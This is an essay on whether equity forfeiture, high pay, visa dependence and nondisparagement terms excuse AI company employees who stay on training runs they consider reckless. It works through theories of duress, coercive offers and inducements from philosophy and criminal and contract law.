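# Equity, pay, visas and nondisparagement terms as excuses for AI workers who do not refuse

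## What refusing costs an AI worker, and what an excuse is

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence believe the work is dangerous but keep doing it, and others leave without saying anything in public. Suppose a researcher has been at an AI company for a few months, and her team is preparing a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model. She thinks the run is reckless because nobody on the team knows how to control what the model will probably be able to do, but she stays and does her part. If a friend asks why, she may mention the stock she would lose by leaving, a salary that few other employers would match, a visa that depends on her job, or a promise not to criticise the company. These reasons help explain why she stays, but whether any of them would excuse her, if staying was wrong, is a separate question.

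An AI worker can refuse in three ways. She can decline a task, by asking for other work or by not doing it. She can resign. Or she can criticise the company in public, while she works there or afterwards. Some people do all three, but each has different consequences for the worker.

A worker who resigns loses her salary and the equity she has not yet earned. Equity is pay in the form of a stake in the company, and most of it becomes the worker's own only over time. A nondisparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. It restricts what she can say, and can do so long after she has left, but it does not stop her from refusing to take part in the run or from resigning. The two can also combine, as in the OpenAI exit agreements that became public in 2024, which put departing workers' already earned equity at risk unless they signed such a promise.

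Holders of certain US work visas have a grace period of up to 60 days to stay in the country after their job ends, whether they resign or are dismissed. A worker on such a visa therefore has reason to avoid anything that puts her job at risk, including declining a task or publishing a critical post. Dismissal also stops her equity from vesting. She can decline a task without much loss only as long as her employer tolerates it.

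### How equity pay works

A grant is a company's promise of a certain amount of equity, usually in one of two forms. A restricted stock unit, or unit for short, is a promise to deliver a share once the worker has met the conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price. If the strike price is $10 and the share is worth $50, the worker gains $40 by using the option. But as SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* points out, she needs cash for the purchase and for any tax on the gain, and a private company's shares have no public market where she could sell some to raise it.

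An equity grant vests, or becomes the worker's own, on a schedule that often runs for four years in technology companies. A worker who leaves before the first vesting date, called the cliff, gets none of the grant. After the cliff, the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on the company's prospectus, reports both schedules in the pay of Anthropic's executives. A quarter of the options that the chief financial officer received in 2024 vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. The chief executive's 2025 units vest quarterly.

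Cliffs have become shorter as companies compete for staff. The industry standard is twelve months, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). OpenAI halved its cliff in April 2025 and reportedly dropped it that December, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly made a similar change. OpenAI reportedly wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their job before any equity had vested, which is some evidence that the threat of dismissal before a cliff makes people cautious. Anthropic's cliff is six months, according to Jacob Coxon in Axios' *Scoop*. Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety after four months with nothing vested.

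Units in a private company may carry a second condition. Most of Anthropic's required both four years of service and a stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which cites the company's filing. Until the company listed in November 2026, employees who had served the four years still could not turn those units into shares.

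While a company is private, workers who want to turn vested shares into cash mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell equity to investors. In OpenAI's offer of October 2025, about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their stock for two years could take part. OpenAI completed another offer, for $7 billion, in 2026, and Сарычева, in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, reported that a listing might slip to 2027.

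People who have left can wait a long time to sell their shares. Andrew Ho resigned from OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months there, to start a company. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a listing and the lock-up that follows it. The shares made up a large part of his wealth. At the time he was arguing in public that AI companies were overvalued, which went against his own financial interest. A former worker who wants to say that a company is dangerous may be in the same position.

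A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a company lists, so that insiders do not flood the market. Anthropic staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them can sell only through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and for many the first sale must come at least 60 days after they make the plan. The lock-up also applies to former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. So it adds little to what a worker loses by resigning, since those who stay have to wait too. It keeps people's savings tied to the share price for months, whether or not they still work there.

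### What she would forfeit

Suppose the researcher's grant consisted of units worth $4 million on the day she joined, vesting monthly over four years after a six-month cliff. The grant is invented but not extravagant. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* (Jacobs) puts OpenAI's average stock pay at about $1.5 million per worker in 2025, and four years at that rate would come to $6 million. She earns one forty-eighth of the grant, or about $83,000, for each month she works. The last two columns of the table show the same departures if the share price has tripled by the time she leaves.

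| She leaves at | Part vested | Keeps | Forfeits | Keeps, price tripled | Forfeits, price tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | none | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Month 6 | 12.5% | $0.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Month 24 | 50% | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |

The cliff adds relatively little to the total. Without it, she would leave at month 4 with four forty-eighths of the grant, about $333,000, and still forfeit nearly $3.7 million. But because of the cliff, waiting from month 4 to month 6 gains her half a million dollars, three times what she vests in two ordinary months. Someone who already thinks the run is reckless therefore has a strong reason to put off her decision until just after the cliff, and by then the run may have started.

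The cliff also holds back pay for work she has already done, which at month 4 is the $333,000. Everything else she forfeits, at any of the three dates, is pay for months she has not yet worked, when she could be earning a salary elsewhere.

A rising share price can make leaving more expensive over time, even as less of the grant remains unvested. Between month 6 and month 24 the unvested part falls from 87.5 to 50 per cent, so a 75 per cent price rise is enough to offset the decline. If the price triples, she gives up $6 million by leaving halfway through, more than the whole grant was worth when she signed. Tripling is plausible. The prospectus valued Anthropic's shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025, and the company sold them to the public at $83 less than eleven months later. Long-serving staff have seen much larger gains. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* put options and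 units at almost $44 million per employee at the offer price. That average does not subtract the cost of exercising the options, and it is a poor guide to what a recent hire would hold.

The sums are smaller with options. If she had 400,000 options with a strike price of $10 and the share price rose from $10 to $30, she would gain $20 on each, or $8 million in all. At month 24 she would forfeit the unvested half, worth $4 million, and she would have to pay $2 million to turn the vested half into shares.

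Share prices also fall. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, with billions of insiders' shares still locked up. A worker deciding whether to resign can only forecast what she would give up, and her forecast may be too high or too low.

### Threats, offers and excuses

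Philosophers and lawyers often think about pressure through the case of a bank teller. A robber points a gun at the teller and orders him to hand over the cash. This is a threat, because refusing would leave the teller worse off than if the robber had never come in. Suppose instead that the robber came without a gun and promised the teller $100,000 for the code to the safe. This is an offer, because the teller could refuse and be no worse off. Few people would think this inducement excused him if he gave up the code.

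In both cases the baseline, or point of comparison, is an ordinary day at the bank. The teller's baseline is easy to find, but the researcher's is harder because she could compare resigning with the job as it stands, with her life before she took it, or with the next best job. Much of the argument about whether unvested equity works as a threat or as an offer depends on that choice.

A bank teller who hands over the cash at gunpoint generally does nothing wrong. A life is worth more than the bank's money, so the teller has a justification, a reason why the act was not wrong in the circumstances. Katz explains in *Excuse: Duress* that criminal lawyers treat such cases as necessity, or the choice of evils. But suppose the robber orders the teller to shut three customers in an airless vault, and the teller obeys to save himself. He has not chosen the lesser evil, and he has acted wrongly. Many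 people would still hesitate to blame him, because they doubt they would have done better. If they are right to hesitate, he has an excuse, a reason why someone who acted wrongly is not to blame, or is less to blame. His excuse is duress, which is pressure, usually a threat, that leaves a person no alternative they could fairly be expected to take. The older common law would still convict him if the customers died, because it never accepted duress as a defence to killing. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law drafted by the American Law Institute, does not rule out the defence for any crime.

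If a robber threatens only to wreck a bank teller's car, most of us would expect the teller to refuse. We might still blame him less for giving in than if he had helped for a fee. This is mitigation, an excuse that lowers blame without removing it. Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* treats excuses in general as considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is appropriate and help to settle when compassion should temper it. On that account excuses can come in degrees, which suits AI workers because the consequences of refusing range from a lost bonus to a forced move abroad.

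Courts would not recognise duress in the researcher's case. Under the Model Penal Code, the pressure has to be unlawful force, or a threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Katz writes that a threat to property is not enough, and neither is the prospect of losing one's house, so someone who robs a bank to pay the mortgage has no defence. A company that stops a worker's equity from vesting after he resigns uses no force and is ordinarily acting lawfully. Moral blame need not follow the same rules, though, and one of Katz's reasons for the defence carries over: a person under duress still chooses, but has no good option, and it would be unfair to punish him for failing to be a hero. Criminal law does not settle how much heroism one may ask of somebody with $3.5 million in unvested units.

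Philosophers dispute the line between excuse and justification. On the classical view, someone is fully excused when they did wrong without being at fault. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues that the standard examples, including duress, can bear directly on whether the act was permissible. If Bruno is right, a heavy enough loss might make it permissible for the researcher to stay, and she would have nothing to apologise for, whereas on the classical view she would have done wrong but not be to blame. Both accounts require someone to judge how much she stood to lose by refusing and what it is fair to ask of her.

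The researcher needs an excuse only if she acted wrongly, and many people who build AI deny that they are doing anything wrong. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An employee who believes that the company is doing so is offering a justification, as is one who says that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Coxon said in his interview with Axios that this second line of thought could tip into excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. The researcher cannot defend the run, since she thinks it is reckless, but she can still believe that she does more good by staying and pressing for tests than her replacement would. If that is true,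 she does not need her equity or anything else as an excuse.

If it is false, or if she does not really believe it, there are three main views of how much she is to blame. The first is that the losses she faces amount to duress, so she is not to blame for staying or keeping quiet. The second is that pay and equity are only inducements, which she could turn down like anyone else, and excuse nothing. The third is that she is still responsible for what she does but deserves less blame, depending on how much she would have lost by refusing.

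## The view that these losses amount to duress

The researcher has the best claim to a full excuse if refusing would ruin her. Suppose she stands to lose more than an unvested grant. She borrowed money to turn her options into shares, which she cannot sell because the company is still private, and she repays the loan out of her salary. She is in the country on a work visa, her husband's right to stay depends on hers, and their son is halfway through hospital treatment. Her manager tells her to finish her part of the training run or leave, and she finishes it.

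The argument for excusing her begins with the claim that we can fairly blame people only for wrongs we could reasonably have expected them to avoid. Hardly anyone would accept bankruptcy, a forced move abroad and a break in a child's treatment to stay out of a project that would probably go ahead without them. So we could not reasonably have expected her to refuse, and it would be unfair to blame her. Katz says in *Excuse* that the law cannot require people to be heroes, and this argument extends that point from punishment to blame.

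This argument applies even if the worker didn't panic and thought about her decision for a week. It also applies regardless of who caused her losses, which is its main difficulty, because philosophers and courts have usually asked whether somebody threatened the person as well as how much she stood to lose.

### Nozick's two baselines

The modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. One person coerces another out of doing something when he aims to stop her and credibly tells her that he will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive, and she holds back partly to avoid that response.

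These conditions also fit an ordinary job. A company tells its staff that it will stop paying them if they stay at home, and they come to work partly for that reason. Nozick separated threats from offers by asking whether refusing would leave the person worse off than in the normal course of events. It would for a bank teller who defies a gunman, but not for an employee who loses pay by staying at home, since employers do not normally pay people for doing no work.

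The word "normal" is ambiguous, as Nozick showed with the case of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave. One day the owner says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave could predict, since refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but it is a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another, since nobody should be beating him. When the predicted and moral baselines differ like this, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

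Losing unvested equity does not count as a threat under either baseline. If the researcher resigns, she loses the units she has not earned, as she knew she would when she signed. She seems to have no moral claim to pay for months she will not work. She has a better claim to the equity she loses by leaving before the cliff, because she has already done the work for it, but she accepted those terms too.

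High pay is similar, because an employer that stops paying someone who has stopped working has withdrawn an offer. Someone who has had high pay for three years may feel differently, since she has come to expect it and losing it seems to put her below the predicted baseline. But the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) recounts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. He leaves his customers worse off than they were, yet he is only making them a poorer offer.

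The manager's ultimatum supports the duress view better. Companies normally dismiss people who will not do their work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firing shirkers is normal in both senses. But the researcher is not shirking. If the run is wrong, the company has no right to her help with it, and dismissing her for declining would leave her worse off than she ought to be. The two baselines then differ, as they did for the slave, and since she would prefer the moral one, Nozick's rule makes the ultimatum a threat. Everything she would lose if dismissed, including her right to stay in the country, makes the threat more serious.

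The company could reply that it believes the run is safe and is entitled to staff it with willing workers. That reply is stronger if the company offers the worker a place on another team and weaker if it fires her to warn her colleagues. The duress argument also covers only workers who have received an ultimatum. Someone who stays without asking to be moved may fear dismissal, but nobody has threatened her with it.

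A company can use either an offer or a threat to get a departing worker to promise not to criticise it. Extra severance pay for signing is an offer. Saying that it will cancel shares she already owns unless she signs is a threat on both baselines, because she expected to keep the shares and they are hers.

### The two-part test

A person can face a real threat and still have an acceptable way to refuse. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer therefore held that a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful, which usually means that it threatens to violate their rights, and leaves them no acceptable alternative to giving in.

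Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, had already argued that the two parts of duress are independent. Suppose a patient sues for $1 million over medical malpractice, and the defendant offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial. The patient accepts because he is afraid of losing and feels that he has no choice. His agreement is still voluntary, because the defendant does nothing wrong by going to trial. Wertheimer also cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, in which a husband signed property over to his wife after she threatened to publicise his affairs. Even if her threat was wrongful, the court was not prepared to say that the fear of embarrassment had controlled his will.

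On this test, the size of the researcher's grant makes little difference. Whether she has $4 million or $40 million unvested, she is under heavy pressure, like the patient who settled, but the company does nothing wrong by not paying her for future work. High pay fails the test for the same reason, and because she could live on what other employers pay. Her visa may well leave her without an acceptable alternative, but a wrongful proposal is harder to find there. A threat to cancel earned shares is wrongful, and whether she could defy it depends on what else she has. A colleague who had already sold $30 million of stock in a tender offer could probably afford to lose the rest, but someone with no other savings might not be able to.

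The researcher with the loan and the sick son may meet both conditions, but only if her manager was wrong to give her the ultimatum. Hill objects in *A Utilitarian Theory of Duress* that theories of this kind are too vague to guide a judge, because they present a value judgement as a fact about the person under pressure. The researcher's case partly supports this objection. Before we could say whether she acted under duress, we would have to decide whether the run was wrong and what a company may demand of its staff, which is what she and her manager disagree about.

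Wertheimer did not think one baseline would serve every purpose. The teaching handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) explains that besides the predicted and moral baselines, he described a phenomenological one, based on how the proposal seems to the person receiving it. This helps explain why forfeiting equity can feel like a penalty. A worker who has been counting her unvested units as savings feels that the company is taking something from her, although she never owned them. That feeling is a good explanation of why she stays but a weak excuse, because people could then acquire an excuse just by getting used to money before they had earned it.

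### The criminal defence

Criminal courts set a much higher bar for duress. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code requires unlawful force or the threat of it, so losing money or status does not qualify, however large the loss.

Finkelstein, in *Duress*, lists the conditions courts generally impose. Someone must have threatened death or serious injury; damage to reputation or peace of mind does not count. The threatened harm must be illegal and imminent, and the defendant must have had no reasonable chance to escape. An attractive offer is no defence, even for a destitute person who agrees to commit a crime in exchange for a high-paying job.

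The researcher would meet almost none of these conditions. Nobody has threatened to hurt her. She would have up to 60 days to leave the country, which is a long time for an imminent threat, and she could escape by resigning, although she would lose a lot. The Code also denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves where such pressure was likely, which is a problem for anyone who knew the risks when they took the job.

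Some lawyers would widen the defence. Finkelstein notes that Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, in their textbook on criminal law, argue that threats to destroy property or reputation should be able to count as duress. Katz discusses an invented case about Frieda, an aspiring novelist who works in a jewellery store. A thief steals the only copy of the novel she has spent seven years writing and threatens to destroy it unless she leaves the store unlocked. We normally expect people to lose their property rather than help with a crime, but Katz does not think it obvious whether Frieda's hopes for the book should count in her favour. A worker who would lose four years of earned shares unless she did as she was told could make a similar plea. But the researcher fears a harm much worse than the burglary that Frieda's help could cause.

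### Cancelling a promise and excusing a wrong

Contract law gives more protection to people under financial pressure. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, describe how the common law at first recognised only severe threats, such as loss of life or limb, as duress, and gradually came to include financial ones. In *Hartsville Oil Mill v. United States* (1926), the US Supreme Court suggested that oppressive conduct could invalidate a contract. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a court held that a developer had put a contractor under economic duress by exploiting the contractor's weak finances.

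Someone who claims economic duress today has to show that the other party's threat or action was improper and left her no reasonable alternative. If she succeeds, the contract is voidable, meaning she may cancel it. Hard bargaining and market pressure do not count as duress.

Kiener and Patterson use a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to show that pressure alone does not determine whether consent is valid. A customer demands entry to a club's VIP area. In the first case he threatens to stop coming if the owner refuses, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 that it can hardly spare, so the owner is under the same pressure in both. But the owner's consent is valid only in the first case, because the customer is free to stay away. A company that will not pay for future work is like the first customer, while one that threatens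 to cancel earned shares, or to give the immigration authorities a false reason for a dismissal, is like the second.

A worker who signs a nondisparagement promise to save her earned shares may therefore be able to cancel it, but the same threat would not necessarily excuse her for wronging other people. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, Wertheimer held that facts that are enough to invalidate a coerced confession may not be enough to relieve a person of responsibility for a coerced act. In 1983 he had offered the two-part test only for agreements and thought that acts needed a different account. Hill reports that Wertheimer later concluded that duress is much harder to establish in criminal cases than in civil ones.

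A threat that is enough to cancel a contract may not be enough to excuse a wrong, partly because the loss falls on different people. When a court cancels a contract because of a threat, the party that made the threat loses. If we excuse the researcher, the loss falls on the people whom the run endangers, and they never threatened her. In *Garrity v. New Jersey*, which Wertheimer cites, the US Supreme Court ruled that investigators of police corruption could not make an officer testify by threatening his job. The same threat would hardly have excused him for taking part in the corruption.

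The amount of pressure needed to excuse someone also depends on what she does under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the threat of a beating might leave a person no choice but to sign a contract, though we might not say the same if she committed murder. This is awkward for the duress view, because the more dangerous the researcher believes the run to be, the less her own losses can excuse her.

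She might answer that her share in the run is small. British judges once gave weight to a similar point. Katz recounts that they allowed duress as a defence for a man who had driven the getaway car for terrorists, but not for a member of a commune who had killed a woman on its leader's instructions. They later abandoned the distinction as unprincipled and refused the defence to accomplices as well. Outside the courts, a small share in a wrong probably counts for something, but it would count just as much for a worker under no pressure.

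### Good people who act wrongly

On most accounts of duress, the pressure either made the act right or interfered with the person's judgement. Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, argues that some central cases fit neither description. Nobody can be equally alert to every moral reason, so good people specialise. A good parent notices her own child's needs sooner than a stranger's and finds it easier to act on them. This usually works well, but it occasionally leads her to do wrong, because she gives too little weight to the people she is not attending to.

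Agule's main example is Abra, a mother in a peaceful country with few economic opportunities. She could join a long queue to emigrate, but she realises that false papers would move her to the front. She deliberates for several weeks, then submits them. The families she overtakes also have children, with just as much at stake, so her act was wrong and unjustified. She also lacks an ordinary excuse, because she was calm, had time to think, and was exercising her usual judgement. Agule adds that it would be condescending to excuse her as if she had not been in control, since caring for her children is what she most wants to answer for.

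Agule defends Abra by combining part of justification with part of excuse. A justified act usually has the balance of reasons on its side and comes from a good moral outlook, but Abra's act has only the good outlook. We usually excuse someone because her judgement is impaired and we therefore cannot reasonably expect her to do better. Abra's judgement is sound, but we still cannot reasonably expect her to give full weight to other people's children, because she is a good mother. Agule calls this combination distinctive duress.

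The researcher who finished the run for the sake of her son fits this account well. It does not matter that she knew the run was reckless, because Agule allows that someone may see the reasons against an act and still fail to act on them. It also does not matter whether anyone threatened her with force, because Agule doubts that the moral defence should be limited to unlawful force, as it is in the Model Penal Code. Agule also distinguishes threats that nobody could resist, which are rare, from threats that we could not reasonably expect a person to resist.

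It is less clear whether the account excuses a worker who has only money to lose. Agule's examples are of people who protect their children, friends and spouses. A worker with $3.5 million in unvested units could say that the money is for her children, and Abra too wanted better prospects for hers. Finkelstein, who also explains duress by character, includes prudence among the traits behind it, and prudence might include protecting one's own savings. But Finkelstein aims to explain the defence as courts already apply it, to threats of death or serious injury.

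Agule's reasoning also supplies an objection to excusing AI workers. Agule thinks good people should be most alert to matters that come up often, have high stakes, and are within their influence. For someone who trains advanced AI systems, the safety of strangers meets all three conditions. Abra had little to do with the other families in the queue, but the researcher works every day with systems she thinks could hurt people. If she has stopped giving weight to that danger, she is not attending to what someone in her job should notice first.

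### Whether duress needs someone who threatens

The researcher's visa is hard to classify because the rule is coercive but was not designed to make her work on the training run. The government makes people on her kind of visa leave the country if they lose their jobs and do not find a way to stay in time. If duress requires a threat meant to make her do the wrong act, she does not have that excuse until a manager gives her an ultimatum. If bad circumstances are enough, she may have it as soon as resigning would force her to leave the country.

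Criminal law generally allows a duress defence only when the threat comes from a person. Katz illustrates this with a driver on a mountain road who finds a drunk lying in his way. If an escaped prisoner is holding a gun on the driver and will shoot him if he stops, the driver may be able to plead duress for running the drunk over. If his brakes have failed and swerving would send him over the edge, he almost certainly cannot, although he faces the same choice between killing and dying. The drafters of the Code defended the distinction on the ground that in the first case the state can still prosecute the gunman. But whether the state has someone else to punish has no bearing on whether the driver deserves blame. Finkelstein calls it ad hoc to sort defences by the source of the threat, and Agule doubts that there is a principled reason to exclude natural causes.

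Contract law also does not count bad circumstances as duress, for a better reason. Kiener and Patterson report that the court in *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* upheld the owners' sale of a painting to secure their safety, because the buyer had not caused their predicament. Kiener and Patterson defend this with Wertheimer's argument that a person with cancer needs to be able to give valid consent to chemotherapy, and a person close to starvation needs to be able to accept a bad job. If desperate circumstances made every agreement voidable, people in trouble would lose the power to make agreements that might help them. But excusing a visa holder for a wrong would not take that power away from her, so the contract rule gives no reason to think that circumstances cannot excuse.

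The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a practical difference between threats and circumstances, which is that people who make threats respond to incentives. If we readily excuse those who give in, threats become more effective and people have more reason to make them, whereas bad weather does not depend on whom we excuse. This suggests being stricter with people who yield to threats than with people in bad circumstances, though the law does the reverse. Visas fall somewhere between the two. A government is unlikely to change its immigration rules because we excuse visa holders more readily, but a company might change how it assigns work. If everyone agreed that visa holders were never to blame for following orders, a company with a reckless project would have a reason to assign it to them.

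On balance, circumstances should be able to count as duress, at least in morality. The driver with failed brakes is no more to blame than the driver with a gun to his head, and a visa holder who would have to leave the country suffers the same loss whether her manager threatens her or she resigns on her own initiative. But if duress does not require a threat, workers who would forfeit equity can also appeal to their circumstances. The reply to them has to be that their losses are not bad enough, since it no longer helps to say that the company is within its rights. Someone who gives up $3.5 million in unvested units and takes another well-paid job is still better off than most people. A visa holder may lose her home and her husband's right to work, and she cannot make up for that with a higher salary somewhere else.

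## The view that pay and equity are only inducements

Suppose the researcher has no loan, no visa that depends on her job, and no sick child. She has been at the company for two years, half of her $4 million in units has vested, and three other AI companies have tried to recruit her. She thinks the training run is reckless but stays on it to get the other half. On the view that pay and equity are only inducements, she has no excuse. She could have turned the job down and been no worse off than before. She took money for doing something she believed to be wrong, which most people think makes it worse. She also agreed to the vesting schedule before she started.

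### What an offer changes

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, separates offers from threats by comparing how good it would be for someone to do an act, and not to do it, if she receives a proposal and if she doesn't. An offer makes one option better for her, a threat makes one option worse, and both leave the other option unchanged. Stevens calls a proposal that makes one option better and the other worse a throffer.

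When the company recruited the researcher from a university, it made working for the company much more attractive and left her university job as it was, so *b* equalled *d* and the proposal was an offer. A grant of $40 million would have raised *a* even more but left *b* unchanged, which is why the size of the sums does not persuade people who hold this view.

One objection is that she can no longer go back to the university job, because someone else has it. If her manager now tells her to work on the run or leave, refusing is worth less to her than it was before he spoke. How much less depends on what other work she can get. Stevens discusses a case from Nozick in which a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 says one day that he will give her the drugs only if she beats somebody up. If the addict has no other source, this is a throffer. If another dealer will sell to her for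 $20, she loses nothing by refusing, and the proposal is only an offer.

The researcher has three other possible employers. Suppose one of them matches her salary and grants her units worth $3 million over four years. If the price of her present units has not changed, she forfeits $2 million by leaving and earns $1.5 million in new units over the two years left on the old ones. She is $500,000 worse off, so on Stevens's definition the ultimatum contains a threat, though a weak one. If their price has tripled, she forfeits $6 million and is $4.5 million worse off.

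Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, holds that a proposal coerces someone only if complying is considerably better for her than refusing, judged by how much the outcomes matter to her, not in money. A robber who demands your money or your life clearly meets this condition. Zimmerman was unsure about a man who threatens to throw ink on your $200 blazer unless you pay him $199. The researcher has far more at stake than a blazer, but she keeps $6 million in vested units if the price has tripled, and she can move to a job much like her present one. Losing the rest might not make her life much worse.

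### Whether an offer can coerce

All this assumes that an offer leaves people free to refuse. Several philosophers think that some offers coerce, and if they are right, the researcher might have a complaint against the company even though it only made her an offer.

Stevens compares two highwaymen. One points a gun at a traveller and says, "Your money or your life." The other points a gun at her, says that he is going to kill her, waits a while, and then makes the same demand. The second highwayman's demand is an offer, because the traveller already expected to die and can now buy her way out. But it would be absurd for him to defend himself by saying that he had only given her an extra option. Stevens concludes that there is no morally relevant difference between a threat and an otherwise identical offer, so if some threats coerce, some offers do too.

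The example is convincing because the second highwayman had put the traveller in danger himself. Zimmerman makes this a condition of coercion. He thinks that most employers, even in the early factories, made genuine offers, since workers would rather have had the job as an option than not. In his view, an employer's offer is coercive if the employer actively prevented the worker from having a feasible alternative that she would have strongly preferred to her situation before the offer. He imagines that a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island, and comes back the next day to offer him a bad job as an alternative to starving. A second factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both owners exploit the man, but that only the kidnapper coerces him.

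The company did not put the researcher on an island. She would prefer a well-paid job without a reckless run, and if one of the three other companies can give her that, nobody is preventing her from having it. Workers could use Zimmerman's argument if they stay in a job because their employer has agreed with others to close off the alternatives. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Justice sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over agreements not to cold-call one another's staff.

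She might also say that she would prefer an industry that trained its models carefully. Zimmerman allows this comparison. He measures wage offers against other economic systems as well as other employers, and he says employers who resist safety regulations may be preventing something better. A company that lobbied against rules for training runs might therefore have kept her from having the same job at the same pay with a safer run. But by this test almost any offer could be coercive, because most people can describe a better world that their employer has helped to prevent. The argument also gives her only a grievance against the company, and she could still take one of the other jobs.

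Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could be coercive even if the person making it had not caused the recipient's trouble. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he describes a millionaire who will pay for an operation to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. Feinberg calls the offer coercive even though it gives her more options, because the millionaire is using her desperation and her only alternative is unbearable. Wertheimer's two-part test gives the opposite result, since the millionaire does not owe her the operation and violates no right of hers by setting a price. Even if Feinberg is right, his argument does not help the researcher. Unlike the mother, who dreads both of her options, the researcher is choosing between a very well-paid job and another well-paid job.

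An encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers* reports the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that workers are collectively unfree if they could not all leave the working class, even if any one of them could. AI researchers may be in a similar position, since other employers could probably not hire all of them at their present pay. But on Cohen's account each of those who could leave may be individually free, and the researcher already has people asking to hire her.

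Harry Frankfurt's account is the most likely to cover someone with good alternatives, because it depends on her state of mind. The teaching handout *Coercion* explains that, for Frankfurt, an offer coerces someone if it arouses a desire that she cannot resist and does not want to be moved by. His example is a man who despises his own wish for fame and tries to overcome it, but cannot turn down an offer that would make him famous. If the researcher hates how much she wants the money and really cannot stop herself, Frankfurt would say that she is not acting freely and would not hold her responsible.

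Few people who stay for the money are in this state. A person can want something badly, and dislike herself for wanting it, and still be able to give it up. If the researcher has turned down a higher salary to live near her family, or because she found the work dull, she can resist money. If she has thought it over and decided that the units are worth more to her than a clear conscience, the decision is her own on Frankfurt's account, and she is responsible for it.

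Even if some offers to AI workers are coercive, it would not follow that they excuse the workers who accept them. A threat excuses a lie more easily than a killing. Zimmerman explains that the liar and the killer are both coerced, but the killer had an obligation to resist. A researcher who accepted a coercive offer would have had such an obligation too.

### Taking money for a wrong

Suppose one building inspector approves a bridge he knows is unsafe because the builder has threatened to hurt him, and another does the same because the builder has paid him $50,000. Hardly anyone would think the payment made the second inspector less to blame. The law of murder in England and Wales treats payment as making the crime worse. A judge sentencing an adult normally starts from a minimum term of 15 years, but from 30 if the defendant killed for payment or other gain.

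The researcher's equity also gives her a stake in the run. If it produces a better model, the share price will probably rise and her units will be worth more. She would then profit from a run that she thinks puts other people at risk.

Her pay does not excuse her, though one can fairly distinguish it from a bribe. The company would pay her the same to work on something harmless, whereas the inspector got his $50,000 only for approving the bridge. But if she could have moved to another team and kept her units, the money gave her no reason to take part in the run. If she would have lost them by declining, the company was paying her partly to work on the run. And if she thinks the whole company is doing something wrong, all of her pay depends on that wrong.

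A better objection is that the size of the sum matters. Somebody who betrays a friend for $100 seems worse than somebody who does it for $10 million, because anyone who would do it for so little can hardly have cared about the friend. This suggests that large sums count slightly in a person's favour, since many decent people would be tempted. But by the same reasoning, somebody who betrays a friend for nothing may be worse still, so payment does not make every wrong worse. A worker who takes part in a reckless run for money is more to blame than one who does it out of fear, or in the sincere belief that the run will help people. But that worker is perhaps no more to blame than one who would have done it unpaid because she does not care who gets hurt.

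The view needs only the more modest claim that the researcher put her own gain ahead of other people's safety, and that the size of the gain explains her choice but does not excuse it. A judge would not reduce the second inspector's sentence on learning that he had received $5 million instead of $50,000.

### Whether money distorts judgement

Money might also excuse a worker by stopping her from seeing the danger. Medical researchers have argued about this for decades, because they pay volunteers to take risks and need their informed consent. An undue inducement is a payment that is improper because of its effect on the person's decision. *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004) treats the problem as corruption of judgement, not coercion, and argues that most payments to research subjects are innocuous. Research ethics professionals are more wary. *The ethical permissibility of financial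 incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 610 of them in the United States, in which 97 per cent approved of reimbursing healthy volunteers but only 58 per cent approved of using money to motivate them.

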